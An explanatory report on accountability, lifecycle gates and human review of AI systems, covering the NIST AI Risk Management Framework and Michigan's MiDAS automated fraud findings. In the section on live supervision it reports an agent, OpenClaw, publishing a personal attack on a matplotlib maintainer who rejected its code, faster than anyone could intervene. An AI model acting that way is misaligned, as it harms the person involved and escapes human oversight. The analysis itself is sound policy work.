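# Accountability and human oversight checkpoints in voluntary AI risk management frameworks

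## Accountability, decision authority and human review

An AI risk management framework is guidance published by a government, standards body or AI company on how an organisation should identify, assess and limit the harm its AI systems could cause. Much of each framework covers who sets the organisation's rules for AI, who may approve or stop a system, who checks its results, and who is accountable when it harms someone. Many of these frameworks are voluntary, so no law requires anyone to follow them, although they can become binding in several ways.

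### Responsibility, accountability and decision authority

In a restaurant, the cook is responsible for cooking the chicken through. The owner may never cook, but must answer to the health inspector if customers fall ill, and may lose the licence. Accountability is this duty to answer for a result, including work that other people did, and to bear the consequences. The head chef can take chicken off the menu or close the kitchen for the night. This power is decision authority, which for an AI system means the recognised power to approve it, refuse it, stop it or exempt it from a rule. In a small café, one person holds responsibility, accountability and decision authority. In a large company, different people usually hold them, which causes problems when the accountable person has no power to stop anything.

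Scholars differ on how accountability relates to responsibility and liability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 overview of the research, treats responsibility (obligations fixed in advance) and liability (legal responsibility, with penalties) as parts of accountability. There is more agreement on the core idea, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body to whom the actor must answer. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability requires a forum that can ask for information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta in 1215, where the forum was 25 elected barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king, and the sanction was armed force.

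*LAAF* (2026), a proposal for software built on language models, splits accountability into five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling on the actor to explain, and consequences. All five have to be present. In a restaurant inspection, they are the owner, the inspector, the hygiene code, the inspection and the loss of the licence. A company policy that only names an "accountable executive" for AI identifies the actor but leaves out the other four elements.

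The accountable person need not have caused the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that an organisation or a law may make someone accountable because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened, or their ability to pay.

### Gates in the life of an AI system

A lifecycle gate is a point at which a named person or body decides whether a whole system may move to the next stage. Software that ranks job applicants for an employer, for example, would pass through seven stages, and most of them should have a gate.

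| Stage | What happens | Decision at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The employer sets out the problem and who could suffer from errors | Should AI do this job at all? |
| Design or purchase | Engineers build the tool, or a buyer compares suppliers | Is this design, or this supplier's evidence, good enough to go on? |
| Testing | Staff run the tool on past applications and count its errors | May it go live, and on what conditions? |
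| Deployment | Recruiters use it on real applicants, often in one department first | May its use widen? |
| Monitoring | Staff track errors and complaints | No fixed gate; bad results go to someone who can suspend the tool |
| Change | The supplier updates the model, or managers want it for promotions too | Does the old approval still hold? |
| Retirement | The employer switches the tool off | Who keeps the records that open complaints depend on? |

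In practice, developers repeatedly return from evaluation to redesign until a model meets their criteria, as Cooper and colleagues describe. Not all frameworks follow these stages. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The gate at "change" is easy to leave out. An approval covers the system that the testers saw, and that system may later change. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 AI professionals. One of them asked whether a developer who set a model's first parameters is still accountable for it after it has learned from new data for six months. That question has no good answer unless somebody has to approve the changed system.

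A gate can also end in an outcome between approval and refusal, either risk acceptance or a waiver. An organisation has a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it has decided to bear. When some risk remains after testing, a person with authority may record a decision to go ahead anyway, which is risk acceptance. A waiver is formal permission not to meet a requirement that would otherwise apply, such as a test for which there is no time. Both record who made the decision, which is much of their value to anyone who later has to work out what happened.

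Applicant ranking is a high-risk use, meaning its errors could seriously affect people's rights, safety or livelihood. US federal documents call a similar class "high-impact AI". High-risk uses usually have the strictest gates and human checks, while a tool that suggests meeting times needs far less oversight.

### Reviewing single results

A gate is a review of the system itself, while output review is a person's check of one recommendation, decision or action the system has produced. In a restaurant, for example, the owner approves a dish for the menu once, while the chef looks at each plate before it leaves the kitchen.

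Approving a system and reviewing its individual decisions are separate checks, and neither can replace the other. Cooper and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin-cancer detector that tests at 94 per cent accuracy. A hospital board might reasonably approve it, but it would still misread about six patients in every hundred, and only someone who looks at individual cases can find those errors. A recruiter who reads one application at a time, however, will not notice that a screening tool ranks women lower on average, because that pattern shows only across hundreds of results.

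Output review takes four forms. One is approval beforehand, or a human in the loop, in which nothing takes effect until a person agrees. For example, a recruiter reads every proposed rejection before the letter goes out. Only this form can stop each error before it does harm, but it is slow, and it fails if the recruiter approves rejections without checking them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, increases that risk.

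With live supervision, or a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The person has to notice a problem and act in time, which is hard with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and act through software tools. Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code change the agent had submitted, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. This all happened too fast for any human overseer to intervene. A stop button would have been of little use, but requiring approval before the agent published anything would have held the attack back until someone had read it.

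Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards takes less work. An auditor might reread fifty of last month's thousand rejections, looking for errors and patterns, and report any bad pattern to whoever can suspend the tool. This comes too late to prevent wrongful rejections in the sample, though the employer may be able to reopen those cases. Finally, the affected person can appeal and ask a human to look again. An appeal can bring in facts that neither the system nor the employer had, but it depends on people knowing that there was a decision to contest, having the energy to contest it, and reaching a reviewer who can reverse it.

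### Many contributors to one result

All this assumes that someone can work out who did what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that, when it causes harm, it may not be obvious who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, apply the argument to machine learning. One group chooses the data and defines the task, another picks the type of model, a third trains and compares versions, and a fourth monitors the chosen one in use. A bias might enter with the data and grow during model selection. Many teams also start from another company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many hands. If that company was vague about proper uses, it may share the blame for a misuse.

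In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 makers of large models, searched public documents for their suppliers, customers, investors and partners, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations across the AI industry. Any single product involves only a small part of that network. The map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

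The frameworks deal with this mainly by separating the developer, the organisation that builds a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The employer with the ranking tool is a deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from July 2026, explains that a deployer has to manage risks that others built in earlier, and that it may not know of them because suppliers withhold what they know or never noticed the risk. The paper proposes that the deployer keep primary responsibility but that each supplier bear a share that matches its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that without good records along the supply chain, the result is a "nobody's fault" environment in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

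Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge". Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that some arrangements contain nobody who could be held accountable, so accountability requires changing the arrangement itself. Their example is OpenClaw, whose licence disclaims liability. The person who ran the agent in the matplotlib incident stayed unidentified for more than a week, which left only the software to blame, and nobody can fine or jail software. But this is an extreme case. An employer that buys a ranking tool can be identified and has assets, and rejected applicants can take it to court. The employer may lack information, but it can demand some of it before buying the tool.

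### Blame without control

Making one named person accountable clarifies who is responsible, but it can also misplace blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

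Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a headline. The operators did make the accident worse, which Elish does not deny, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the failure and had kept the reactor running.

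Experiments partly support Elish. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged errors for which two teammates shared moral responsibility. They held a human more responsible when the other teammate was an AI than when it was a human with the same tasks, even when they were judging themselves. Earlier work on automated driving is mixed, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). In one experiment, when both members of a driving team erred, people blamed the automated member less. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation the experiment covered. The team experiments are the closer comparison for a reviewer, who works alongside a machine, and in those people judged the machine more leniently.

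Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" when someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. Their evidence is thin, only six of the more than 500 passages they coded, but the danger is easy to see. A recruiter might have to sign off three hundred rankings a day without seeing how the tool reached them, and need a director's permission to overrule one. Such a reviewer protects the employer more than the applicants. Effective review requires time, information and the authority to overrule the tool.

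### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

An organisation may adopt a voluntary framework in full, in part or not at all, and no regulator can fine it merely for ignoring the text. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, describes NIST's AI standards, guidelines and risk frameworks as voluntary. A manager in an organisation that has adopted a framework can still discipline an employee who skips a checkpoint, but there is no sanction from outside. Kun compares this with other industries, where makers of network equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers would not buy untested products, and cars are inspected because the law requires it. In 2025 Kun judged neither kind of pressure strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

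There are six main ways to add that pressure:

- A government instructs its own agencies to follow a framework, or rules that draw on it.
- A buyer writes the framework's requirements into a contract, and the supplier then owes them to that buyer.
- A legislature creates a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects or favours organisations that followed a named framework.
- A standards body turns guidance into a technical standard, against which auditors can certify a company or which a law can accept as a way to comply.
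- A supervisor with power over an industry, such as a bank regulator, examines how firms manage their AI and can demand changes.
- A law requires a company to publish its own safety framework and then holds the company to what it published.

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", a term that in the White House's view implies tools that merely copy human thinking (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The new name was already a term of art, usually for a machine far more capable than people (Croxton, *'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). But the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI, so "SI" in a federal document covers an ordinary applicant-ranking tool as much as the most capable model. According to Wiley Rein,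 the order leaves earlier documents unchanged.

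## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The main voluntary framework in the United States comes from NIST, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. Congress ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. A roadmap that NIST published alongside the framework describes the goal as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) traces this kind of assignment to 2013, when the White House ordered NIST to write a cybersecurity framework. The Trump and Biden administrations later ordered similar work on AI.

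NIST spent 18 months on the framework, and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. After two drafts and two workshops in 2022, NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The first complete edition of the Playbook, a companion volume of suggestions, followed on 30 March.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) consists of 72 numbered outcomes under four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. Under Map, staff work out what a system is for and whom it could hurt. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers acting on the results, including deciding whether to use the system at all. Most organisations would start with Govern and then Map, but NIST does not require a particular order, and it lets organisations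 choose which outcomes to pursue.

Each outcome in the framework is a sentence describing a well-run organisation. Govern 1.6, for example, reads in part "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". The framework leaves who should build the inventory and what belongs in it to the Playbook, which offers suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading for each outcome. These suggestions are optional too, and NIST tells readers they can borrow "as many – or as few" as they like.

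### Policies, roles and executives under Govern

Suppose a public benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month and buys an AI system that recommends approval or denial for each one. The system is wrong on 4 per cent of them, or 400 a month. Some of those errors would deny money to people who are entitled to it, so this is a high-risk use.

Under the first four Govern outcomes, the office would write its rules. It would document the laws that apply to the system (1.1), which bind the office whether or not it uses the framework. It would include the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and fairness, in its policies (1.2). It would use its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management each system needs (1.3), and set up the risk management process through transparent policies and controls (1.4).

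NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, describes a common way to do the third of these tasks, which is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity. Suppose the office rates severity from 1 to 10 and gives a wrong benefits recommendation a 10. At a 4 per cent error rate, the system scores 0.4. A tool that suggests appointment times might be wrong 20 per cent of the time, but with a severity of 1 it scores only 0.2, so the benefits system gets more attention. If the office had rated a wrong benefits recommendation at 4, the benefits system would score 0.16 and the appointment tool would rank as riskier. The organisation chooses the scale, and a manager who wants less scrutiny for a system can often get it by choosing a lower severity rating.

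Rules go out of date, so Govern 1.5 covers monitoring and periodic review, with defined roles and a set frequency. Govern 1.6 covers the inventory of AI systems, which an office needs because it cannot review a system that its managers have forgotten about. NIST suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory and listing every system, or at least the high-risk ones. A good inventory would let the office quickly find out when the supplier last updated the benefits model and how many people it affects.

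In Govern 2.1, NIST asks organisations to document who does what in managing AI risk and who reports to whom. The Playbook lists roles to define, from the board of directors to procurement staff. It also suggests managing development and testing separately, because people who have spent a long time building a system are poor judges of whether to abandon it. In some organisations the testers report to a risk department or directly to executives, which makes them harder to bypass.

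The next item (2.2) covers training for the organisation's staff and partners. The Playbook distinguishes training for technical staff from training for people in oversight roles, and suggests defining how anyone can escalate a concern.

Govern 2.3 contains the framework's fullest statement on accountability, a single sentence under which executive leadership "takes responsibility" for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Executives seldom test or operate a system themselves, so the responsibility they take on is mostly accountability. The Playbook suggests that they declare the organisation's risk tolerances and delegate "power, resources, and authorization" to each appropriate level of management. Without that delegation, the staff who first notice a fault could not act on it. NIST adds that some organisations give one officer the authority and budget to look after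 all their AI systems.

Human oversight has its own outcome, 3.2, under which an organisation defines and differentiates the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them. The two roles are easy to confuse. A caseworker who uses the system's recommendation to decide an application is a user. If the office also relies on that caseworker to catch the system's errors, oversight may get only the time left over from deciding applications. NIST suggests proficiency standards and training for both roles. The Playbook's reading list for 3.2 includes Elish's paper on moral crumple zones, so NIST was aware that oversight can go wrong.

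The last two categories concern parties outside the organisation. Under Govern 5, the organisation collects and uses feedback from people other than the team that built or deployed the system. NIST suggests giving people a way to seek redress for faulty outputs, and warns against "participation washing", or consultation for show. Govern 5 also contains the Playbook's clearest reference to lifecycle gates, a sub-point under 5.2 that suggests policies for the "approval, conditional approval, and disapproval" of a system's design, implementation and deployment.

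Govern 6 covers suppliers. NIST suggests policies that require insight into how a supplier's system works, thorough testing, and complete instructions for use. The organisation should also plan for the failure of any high-risk third-party system (6.2), for instance by keeping a backup. The framework doesn't oblige suppliers to cooperate, so an office that buys its system would have to make cooperation a term of the contract.

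### Decisions in the other three functions

After Map, NIST writes in the Core, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter, suggests that the organisation set a maximum risk tolerance, above which it will not deploy the system or will retire it early, and consider whether a method without AI would do the job better. The decision may take account of feedback from interested parties but should stay independent of their financial or reputational interests. If the risks are too hard to map, the organisation may consider that a reason not to proceed.

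Independence from financial interests is hard to achieve. In the benefits office, the head of information technology may have proposed the purchase, and the finance director may already have counted the savings. NIST does not explain how to keep their interests out of the decision, or who else should make it.

Under Map 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight of a particular system. For high-risk systems, the Playbook calls it "of vital importance" to evaluate how effective the oversight is before deployment, and it suggests testing again after any extensive change. Writing "a caseworker reviews each recommendation" into its policy would not be enough for the benefits office, because that only defines the oversight. The office would also have to test its caseworkers along with its software, perhaps by including applications with known wrong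 recommendations in a trial batch and counting how many the caseworkers correct.

NIST describes oversight arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous, but does not say which to use. The Playbook says that "questions remain about how to configure humans and automation" for managing risk. It is more specific about what reviewers need to know (Map 3.4). A doctor who uses a diagnostic system brings medical knowledge and will probably not need to learn data science. The same should be true of caseworkers, who know the benefits rules, though they do need to know where the system tends to fail.

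In Measure, the main check on the developers is 1.3, under which regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors from elsewhere, or both. This is a fairly weak check, since a colleague from the next team would qualify. In the Playbook text that myctrl.tools reproduces, NIST goes a little further and suggests separate testing teams so that they can make independent decisions. Two other Measure outcomes affect what happens at a gate. Under 2.6, the organisation demonstrates before deployment that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Under 3.3, it gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and uses the results when it evaluates the system. A run of successful appeals would then count as evidence against the system as a whole.

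Manage 1.1 is the decision whether development or deployment should proceed, but the Core's wording, "a determination is made", does not specify who makes it. The organisation can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept any remaining risk (1.3), and it documents what is left over for buyers and users (1.4). NIST's *Manage*, the corresponding Playbook chapter, suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted and by what procedure. NIST does not specify how senior a person must be to accept a risk. The Core contains no waiver procedure and hardly needs one, because an organisation can leave out any outcome without asking.

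Manage 2.4 calls for organisations to have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and for the people responsible for doing so to know that they are. The Playbook suggests that organisations set thresholds in advance for bypassing a system or switching it off, keep the evidence, investigate the cause, and decide what the system must achieve before it returns to use.

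Manage 4.1 adds monitoring plans, which include "appeal and override". An override lets a person replace the system's result. The suggested actions under 4.1 cover monitoring and testing at length but do not specify who hears an appeal, how quickly, or with what power to reverse a decision. In the Govern chapter, NIST suggests giving people a way to contest "problematic" outcomes but also omits those details.

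### The benefits office's choices

To apply the framework, the office has to name who is responsible for each decision and set numerical limits. Its director owns the AI policy and sets the risk tolerance at 5 per cent, so the office will not use a system that gets more than one recommendation in twenty wrong. The director also signs the go/no-go decision after the Map function, because the head of information technology wants the purchase too much to judge it impartially.

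The quality-control unit, which had no part in choosing or setting up the system, then tests it on 2,000 past applications that senior caseworkers have decided afresh. The system is wrong on 80 of them, or 4 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 3.1 and 4.9 per cent, so the system passes narrowly.

The average error rate also obscures a difference between denials and approvals that matters for output review. Suppose that in a normal month the system recommends 3,000 denials, of which 240 are wrong, and 7,000 approvals, of which 160 are wrong. The overall error rate is 4 per cent, but it is 8 per cent for denials and only about 2 per cent for approvals. A mistaken denial can also leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a mistaken approval mainly costs the office money. The office therefore has a caseworker review every recommended denial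 before it takes effect. Approvals take effect at once, and quality control rereads 5 per cent of them afterwards.

That sample of 350 approvals will contain about 8 of the 160 mistaken ones, and the other 152 or so will go through unreviewed. The caseworkers' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, determines how many of the 240 mistaken denials they stop. Before the system goes live, the director signs a risk acceptance that covers the errors likely to get past both checks.

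The duty manager can halt the system at any time without asking permission and return all applications to caseworkers. The duty manager must do so if errors in quality control's weekly sample pass 6 per cent, and only the director can allow a restart. If the supplier replaces the model, quality control repeats its tests on the new one and the director signs again. An appeals officer who took no part in the first decision can reverse it.

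| Choice | What NIST asks for | What NIST leaves to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the policy | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions (Govern 2.3) | Which executive |
| Acceptable error | A documented risk tolerance (Map 1.5) | The figure, and which errors count most |
| Testers | People who were not front-line developers, or outside assessors (Measure 1.3) | Which team, and whether it can block deployment |
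| Signatures at the gates | A go/no-go decision after Map and a decision to proceed (Manage 1.1) | Who signs, and on what evidence |
| Updated models | Change management (Manage 4.1) | Whether an update needs a new approval |
| Outputs that a person reviews | Oversight processes that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented (Map 3.5) | Which outputs, when, and how good the reviewers must be |
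| Power to halt | Assigned responsibility for switching the system off (Manage 2.4) | Who holds it, and what triggers it |
| Appeals | A way to appeal and override outcomes (Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1) | Who decides, how fast, and with what power |

The framework is voluntary, so none of these choices are mandatory, including those in the middle column. An office that adopts the framework in full accepts the middle column but must still work out the right-hand column, which contains most of the difficult decisions.

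Some of those decisions also depend on resources, such as staff, that a policy document cannot supply. When the duty manager halts the system, applications keep arriving at 10,000 a month. NIST suggests planning for backup systems, and in this case the backup is caseworkers. If the office has cut its caseworkers since buying the software, the duty manager has the authority to stop the system but cannot realistically use it.

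### Outcomes without thresholds or names

The main criticism of the framework is that two very different organisations can both follow it. A second benefits office might set its tolerance at 15 per cent, make an "AI steering group" responsible for everything, have a caseworker reread one denial in a hundred after the letters have gone out, and let only the steering group, which meets monthly, stop the system. It could still document the same framework outcomes as the first office. An applicant who learns that an office "follows the NIST framework" cannot tell which kind of office it is. Choi calls NIST's software work "un-standards" in the title of the 2025 article, and the word fits here because an outsider cannot use the framework to pass or fail anyone.

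NIST's roadmap describes a single framework for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, whatever they use AI for. Acceptable error rates differ between those uses. An error rate of 4 per cent would be excellent in a system that recommends films and alarming in one that doses insulin. Organisational structure varies just as much. Some industries use "three lines of defense", in which separate teams answer for development, risk management and auditing, but NIST acknowledges that this may be impractical for a small organisation.

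This is a convincing reason to leave out numerical thresholds, since any universal threshold would be far too strict for most uses or far too lax for the dangerous ones. It is a less convincing reason not to ask for named people. NIST could have asked every organisation, including the firm with six employees, to name one person who may switch the system off, without deciding who that should be. The Playbook comes close when it asks whether the people who receive concerns about a system have the authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use, but that is one optional question among hundreds. NIST could also have asked organisations to publish their risk tolerances, whatever the figure, because the second benefits office might find 15 per cent hard to defend in public.

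The framework also does not make organisations answer to an outside body. Of the five elements of accountability in *LAAF*, it helps with the actor and the standards, and its appeals give affected people some means of calling for an explanation. It does not supply a forum with the power to impose consequences, and a voluntary document could hardly do so by itself. However, legislators have begun to cite the framework in state laws, where its vagueness starts to have legal effects.

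NIST makes the framework more specific through profiles, each of which applies it to one technology or sector. It published a generative AI profile in July 2024. The profile's actions under Govern 3.2 include defining acceptable uses for these systems and which requests an application should refuse. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, from the newsletter tagcai, interprets these actions as calling for a map of roles that shows who owns the system at each stage, what evidence passes from one stage to the next, and who has authority when something serious goes wrong. If the benefits office used a language model to draft its denial letters, an acceptable-use policy could settle whether a caseworker must read each letter before it goes out. The profile is more concrete than the Core, but the organisation still chooses the people and sets the limits.

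### Evidence of use

Organisations do not have to report using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, and there seems to be no reliable independent count of how many use it. The figure of more than 240 organisations refers to contributors, which may or may not have changed their own practices afterwards.

The lack of data partly reflects how NIST measures its work in general. A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory develop better measures of its projects' impact and apply them across all its work. Because the laboratory faces constraints on surveying the people who use its work, the reviewers suggested substitutes, such as tracking outside contributions to its documents, problems that adopters report, and the share of companies that return to collaborate.

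These substitutes would show interest in the framework, but not whether it has made anyone safer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare outcomes such as wrongful denials and successful appeals in organisations before and after adoption, or between adopters and similar organisations that did not adopt. References to the framework in laws and government instructions are better documented. They are good evidence that officials find it useful as a common text, but weak evidence about what happens inside an office that has adopted it.

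### The revision and the draft of version 2.0

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the revision is to eliminate references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change.

Of these subjects, only diversity has much text to remove from the Core. The 72 outcomes do not mention misinformation or climate change by name, although Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Govern 3 is a whole category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Under its first outcome, a diverse team informs decisions about risk. Map 1.2 similarly covers diversity among the people who study a system's context. NIST justified these passages on practical grounds, arguing that people with different backgrounds and expertise are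 more likely to notice problems. For example, someone who has lived on benefits might see at once why applicants with irregular wages keep getting denied.

Govern 3 also includes outcome 3.2, on roles in human oversight. Deleting the whole category would remove the only Govern outcome that deals directly with human oversight of AI systems, and would leave Map 3.5 referring to oversight policies that Govern no longer mentioned. An editor could easily avoid this by moving 3.2 to Govern 2. Its wording has nothing to do with diversity, and it would fit just as well there, beside the other outcomes on roles and training.

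On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, for public comment.

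## Human reviewers in Michigan's fraud system and in experiments

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how good its human reviewers must be. Michigan is one of the few places with large-scale evidence on whether reviewers notice a machine's errors. Its unemployment agency used software to find benefit fraud and later rechecked more than 60,000 of the findings, counting those the computer made alone separately from those that also went to an investigator.

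### How MiDAS reached a finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013 and decided fraud cases by itself until August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules, and did not learn from data. The agency wrote the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code.

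A case usually began with a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a claimant had drawn. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant did not answer, the logic tree produced a finding of intentional fraud. Some of the multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which is what distinguishes fraud from an honest mistake.

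The bill that followed covered the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the state could intercept their tax refunds and garnish their wages. Because the agency made errors in notifying people, many learned of the finding only after the deadline.

Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own calculations. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and where weekly figures were missing, the agency spread the total evenly across the weeks. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. The agency's method assigns $500 to every week, so the worker seems to have hidden seven weeks of earnings. In a notice to one claimant, the agency listed her wages as $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. It billed her $24,530,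 including $18,824 in penalties.

### What staff could see and change

Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire. The case file showed who had done each step, listing either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant MiDAS. But employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS, which led to a finding of fraud if a claimant had not replied.

The court reviewed the files of five plaintiffs. One file listed employees' names at every stage but one. The agency had sent the questionnaire to an address the claimant said she had left, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She phoned in a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding, which she overturned on appeal in 2017. In another file, an employee had opened the cases and "batch" had decided them within seconds, between 8 p.m.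 and 1 a.m. An agency witness who had reviewed that file still thought an examiner had made the findings.

An employee who scrutinised the output carefully and then applied the rules would have reached the same result, so this was not mainly automation bias. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had suggested instead that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. Only examiners who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to "reverse" a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants, though that hesitation may have been one of the agency's better safeguards.

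The agency's director had the authority to change the rules, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice was not followed, though it is unclear which of two directors he told. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection. When claimants phoned her staff to dispute a finding, agency policy was to have them hang up and call a different number.

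In August 2015 the director switched off automatic fraud decisions because employees had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. They took almost two years to catch the fault, and they caught it by noticing a pattern across many cases. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote to the director that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation that November.

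### What the state's review found

An often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an early, partial review, which Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). The agency published fuller results the following August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, the agency reversed 85 per cent, or about 34,000. MiDAS had referred another 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those findings, or about 9,900. Overall, it reversed about 70 per cent of the findings. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

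The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't measure how much. The cases that reached them may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The review also covered only cases that had ended in a fraud finding. If an investigator cleared a claimant in 2014, that case is not counted, so the figures cannot show what share of wrong accusations investigators caught.

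They do show that investigators missed many errors, and an interim count from May 2017 helps explain why. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's reasons for reversing 6,872 findings in which staff had been involved. In 72 per cent of them, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who worked from the same averaged wages had little chance of seeing that they were wrong. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

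### The response of the courts and the legislature

Grant Bauserman, one of the claimants, received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people in his position could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without meaningful notice and a chance to be heard. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to such damages. The third would have kept an older legal test, which the claimants had not asked the court to replace, and would have refused damages under it.

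The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims over its mistakes, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the settlement, Bridge Michigan reported in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024), an average of about $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. The agency had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it reversed.

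Individual officials fared better. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the last two agency supervisors in the other lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (reproduced on FindLaw). The four claimants left in that case had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before they lost any money. No earlier case had made clear that such a procedure was unlawful, so the supervisors had immunity. The court did not decide whether the procedure was lawful.

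The legislature responded by requiring a human decision, through a bill that came before the Michigan House in October 2015 (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*). The *Michigan Employment Security Act* now forbids a fraud finding based "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was intentional. The word "independently" matters because an employee who followed the old logic tree by hand would satisfy a rule that only required a person, but would hardly be judging intent.

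### Experiments with flawed advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Requiring it could therefore make things worse by making faulty systems seem safe. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks.

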